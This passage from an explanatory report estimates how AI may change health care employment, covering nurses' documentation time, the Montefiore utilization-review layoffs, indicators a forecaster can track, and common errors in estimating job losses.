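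Jeffery Talbert, who heads a university department of AI and health in Georgia, told Congress that AI is changing health care jobs without eliminating occupations, though he conceded that evidence on long-term displacement is limited (Talbert, in *Building an AI-Ready America*). He also said that full-time clinicians do the work of 1.2 people because of notes, messages and insurance forms. On that figure, AI would have to save 17 per cent of their hours just to bring them down to their contracted hours. The central estimate for primary care in 2036 is a slightly smaller saving, so clinics might use all of it to shorten clinicians' days.

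Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of the Permanente Medical Group, sees the 693,000 jobs that health care and social assistance added in 2025 as a warning. He attributes the growth to hospitals hiring people instead of redesigning care. He expects AI to spread first where clinicians are scarcest, then quickly elsewhere once it produces better results at lower cost. He blames fee-for-service payment for the delay, and it could hold AI back for longer than he expects.

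### Nurses

Bedside nurses are hard to replace because much of their work is physical. In the American study of 767 nurses, documentation took 35 per cent of their time. If software could draft all of it, nurses used it for two thirds of their notes, and it saved 18 per cent of the time spent on those notes, as AI scribes do for doctors, *m* would be 0.35 × 0.67 × 0.18, or about 0.04.

Even that may be optimistic. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the shift of a fictional nurse based on real nurses' accounts. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one night. An AI system sets her schedule, a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another patient's room, and she spends much of the shift correcting AI summaries and orders. Hospitals often don't say who is responsible when a tool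 is wrong.

A composite character can't show how common this is, but a survey found something similar. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* found that half of the nurses who regularly use AI said it saved them little or no time the last time they used it. Among nurses with training, 24 per cent saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16 per cent of those without it. Incredible Health is a recruitment firm, and nurses who got training may work in better-run hospitals. AI probably saves nurses little time now, but it could save more as hospitals learn to use the tools.

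Wells and Park also argue that the United States has no nursing shortage, whereas Talbert cites federal projections of a shortage of more than 100,000 registered nurses by 2038. If Wells and Park are right, time saved on the wards is more likely to lead to job losses, because there is no backlog of work to fill it. Conditions also vary widely by state. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that makes these projections, expects the supply of licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, to meet 21 per cent of demand in Alaska in 2038 and 139 per cent in Oklahoma.

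Wells has said that care workers currently face a greater threat from worse jobs than from fewer jobs, according to Proof News' *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*. A headcount forecast would miss a decline in job quality.

Nurses with desk jobs are more exposed. In May 2026 Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, told all 12 nurses in its utilization review department that it would eliminate their jobs in July. The nurses checked patients' files to make sure insurers would pay for the care. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that their union blames software from Datavant. The hospital calls the union's account inaccurate and describes the software as a non-clinical program that helps with paperwork. One nurse said managers had denied that the software was AI.

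According to Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026), the nurses began using the software after a strike in early 2026 and thought it was meant to clear the backlog of cases. When the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it, and a few months later they lost their jobs. A shortage can therefore make it easier to introduce software that keeps doing the work after the shortage ends.

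The case fits the earlier judgement that reviewing insurance claims is a weak bundle of tasks, though twelve jobs are too few to draw conclusions about a profession of millions. It also shows a gap in Wachter's forecast, because a count of "clinical" jobs would include these licensed nurses even though their administrative tasks resemble the ones he expects AI to take.

### Signs that a forecast is going wrong

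A forecaster can check the inputs every year, well before headcount changes.

| Sign | Where to read it | Recent reading | Change that should raise the estimate of job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician minutes per service | Time stamps in hospital records; studies with a comparison group | Chest CT drafts 28% faster in one Beijing hospital's second year | Radiologists' total hours per scan fall by more than 5% before 2031 |
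| Waiting times | Survey of appointments in 15 American cities | 31 days on average in 2025 | Waits shorten while the number of clinicians stays flat |
| Vacancies | Job sites and hospitals' announcements | 1,470 radiology jobs open for over 60 days in May 2026 | Old vacancies disappear while scans keep rising |
| Pay | Doximity's and Medscape's annual surveys | Radiologists' pay up 7.5% in 2024 | A specialty's pay lags behind other doctors' for several years |
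| Hiring of juniors | Annual match of doctors to residency places | 44,344 places in 2026 | Hospitals offer fewer places in specialties that use AI most |
| Services completed without a signature | Medicare billing for autonomous AI; Utah's AI office | 2.2% of diabetic eye imaging, 2019–2023 | The share passes 10% for any common service |

The thresholds are judgements. Each sign can move for reasons unrelated to AI, so a forecaster should look for several moving together. For example, shorter waits with rising pay might mean that more patients have lost their insurance, while shorter waits with falling vacancies and stagnant pay would suggest that clinicians have spare time.

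None of the signs pointed to falling demand for doctors in 2026. In Doximity's latest pay report, based on nearly 23,000 surveys, more than 80 per cent of doctors said the shortage had affected their practice (Becker's ASC Review, *How the workforce shortage is affecting physicians in 10 stats*, 2026). Hospitals offered 1,449 radiology training places in 2025, about a third more than in 2010 (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, 2026).

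A fall in junior hiring is probably the earliest warning, because a hospital can leave a training place empty without dismissing anybody. Trilliant Health reports that 16.4 per cent of family medicine places went unfilled in 2026, but that figure reflects students' choices as well as hospitals' needs. A fall in the number of places offered is therefore better evidence of lower demand than a fall in the number filled.

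Forecasters should watch the signature count most closely, because it measures the change that separates the central forecasts from the extreme one. State law will often change first. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that at least 47 states are considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI. Forecasters should separate the bills that would remove a clinician's approval from those that would require it.

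### Common errors

Headcount alone doesn't show how AI changes the need for radiologists. If the central radiology forecast came true, a newspaper could report in 2036 that AI had eliminated no jobs, although hospitals would need 15 fewer radiologists than they would without AI. The forecaster also has to track training places to see whether there would have been radiologists to fill those 15 posts.

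A forecaster who used the 85 per cent benchmark score of Microsoft's diagnostic system as coverage (*c*) in the 2036 radiology forecast would get 93 radiologists instead of 107, turning growth into decline. Exposure scores can also be mistaken for coverage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that its ratings don't forecast employment, adoption or productivity. They only rank occupations against one another. They treat tasks as independent, so they can be too high for jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. They also rely partly on assessments of AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, so they can be too low for what current models can do.

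One specialty's results don't prove what will happen in another. Even within one profession, the same software can leave one employer short of staff and another overstaffed. Giving screening readers the same outside growth as hospital radiologists would raise the 2036 forecast from 62 readers to 75. Applying iKang's cuts to an American hospital would be the reverse mistake.
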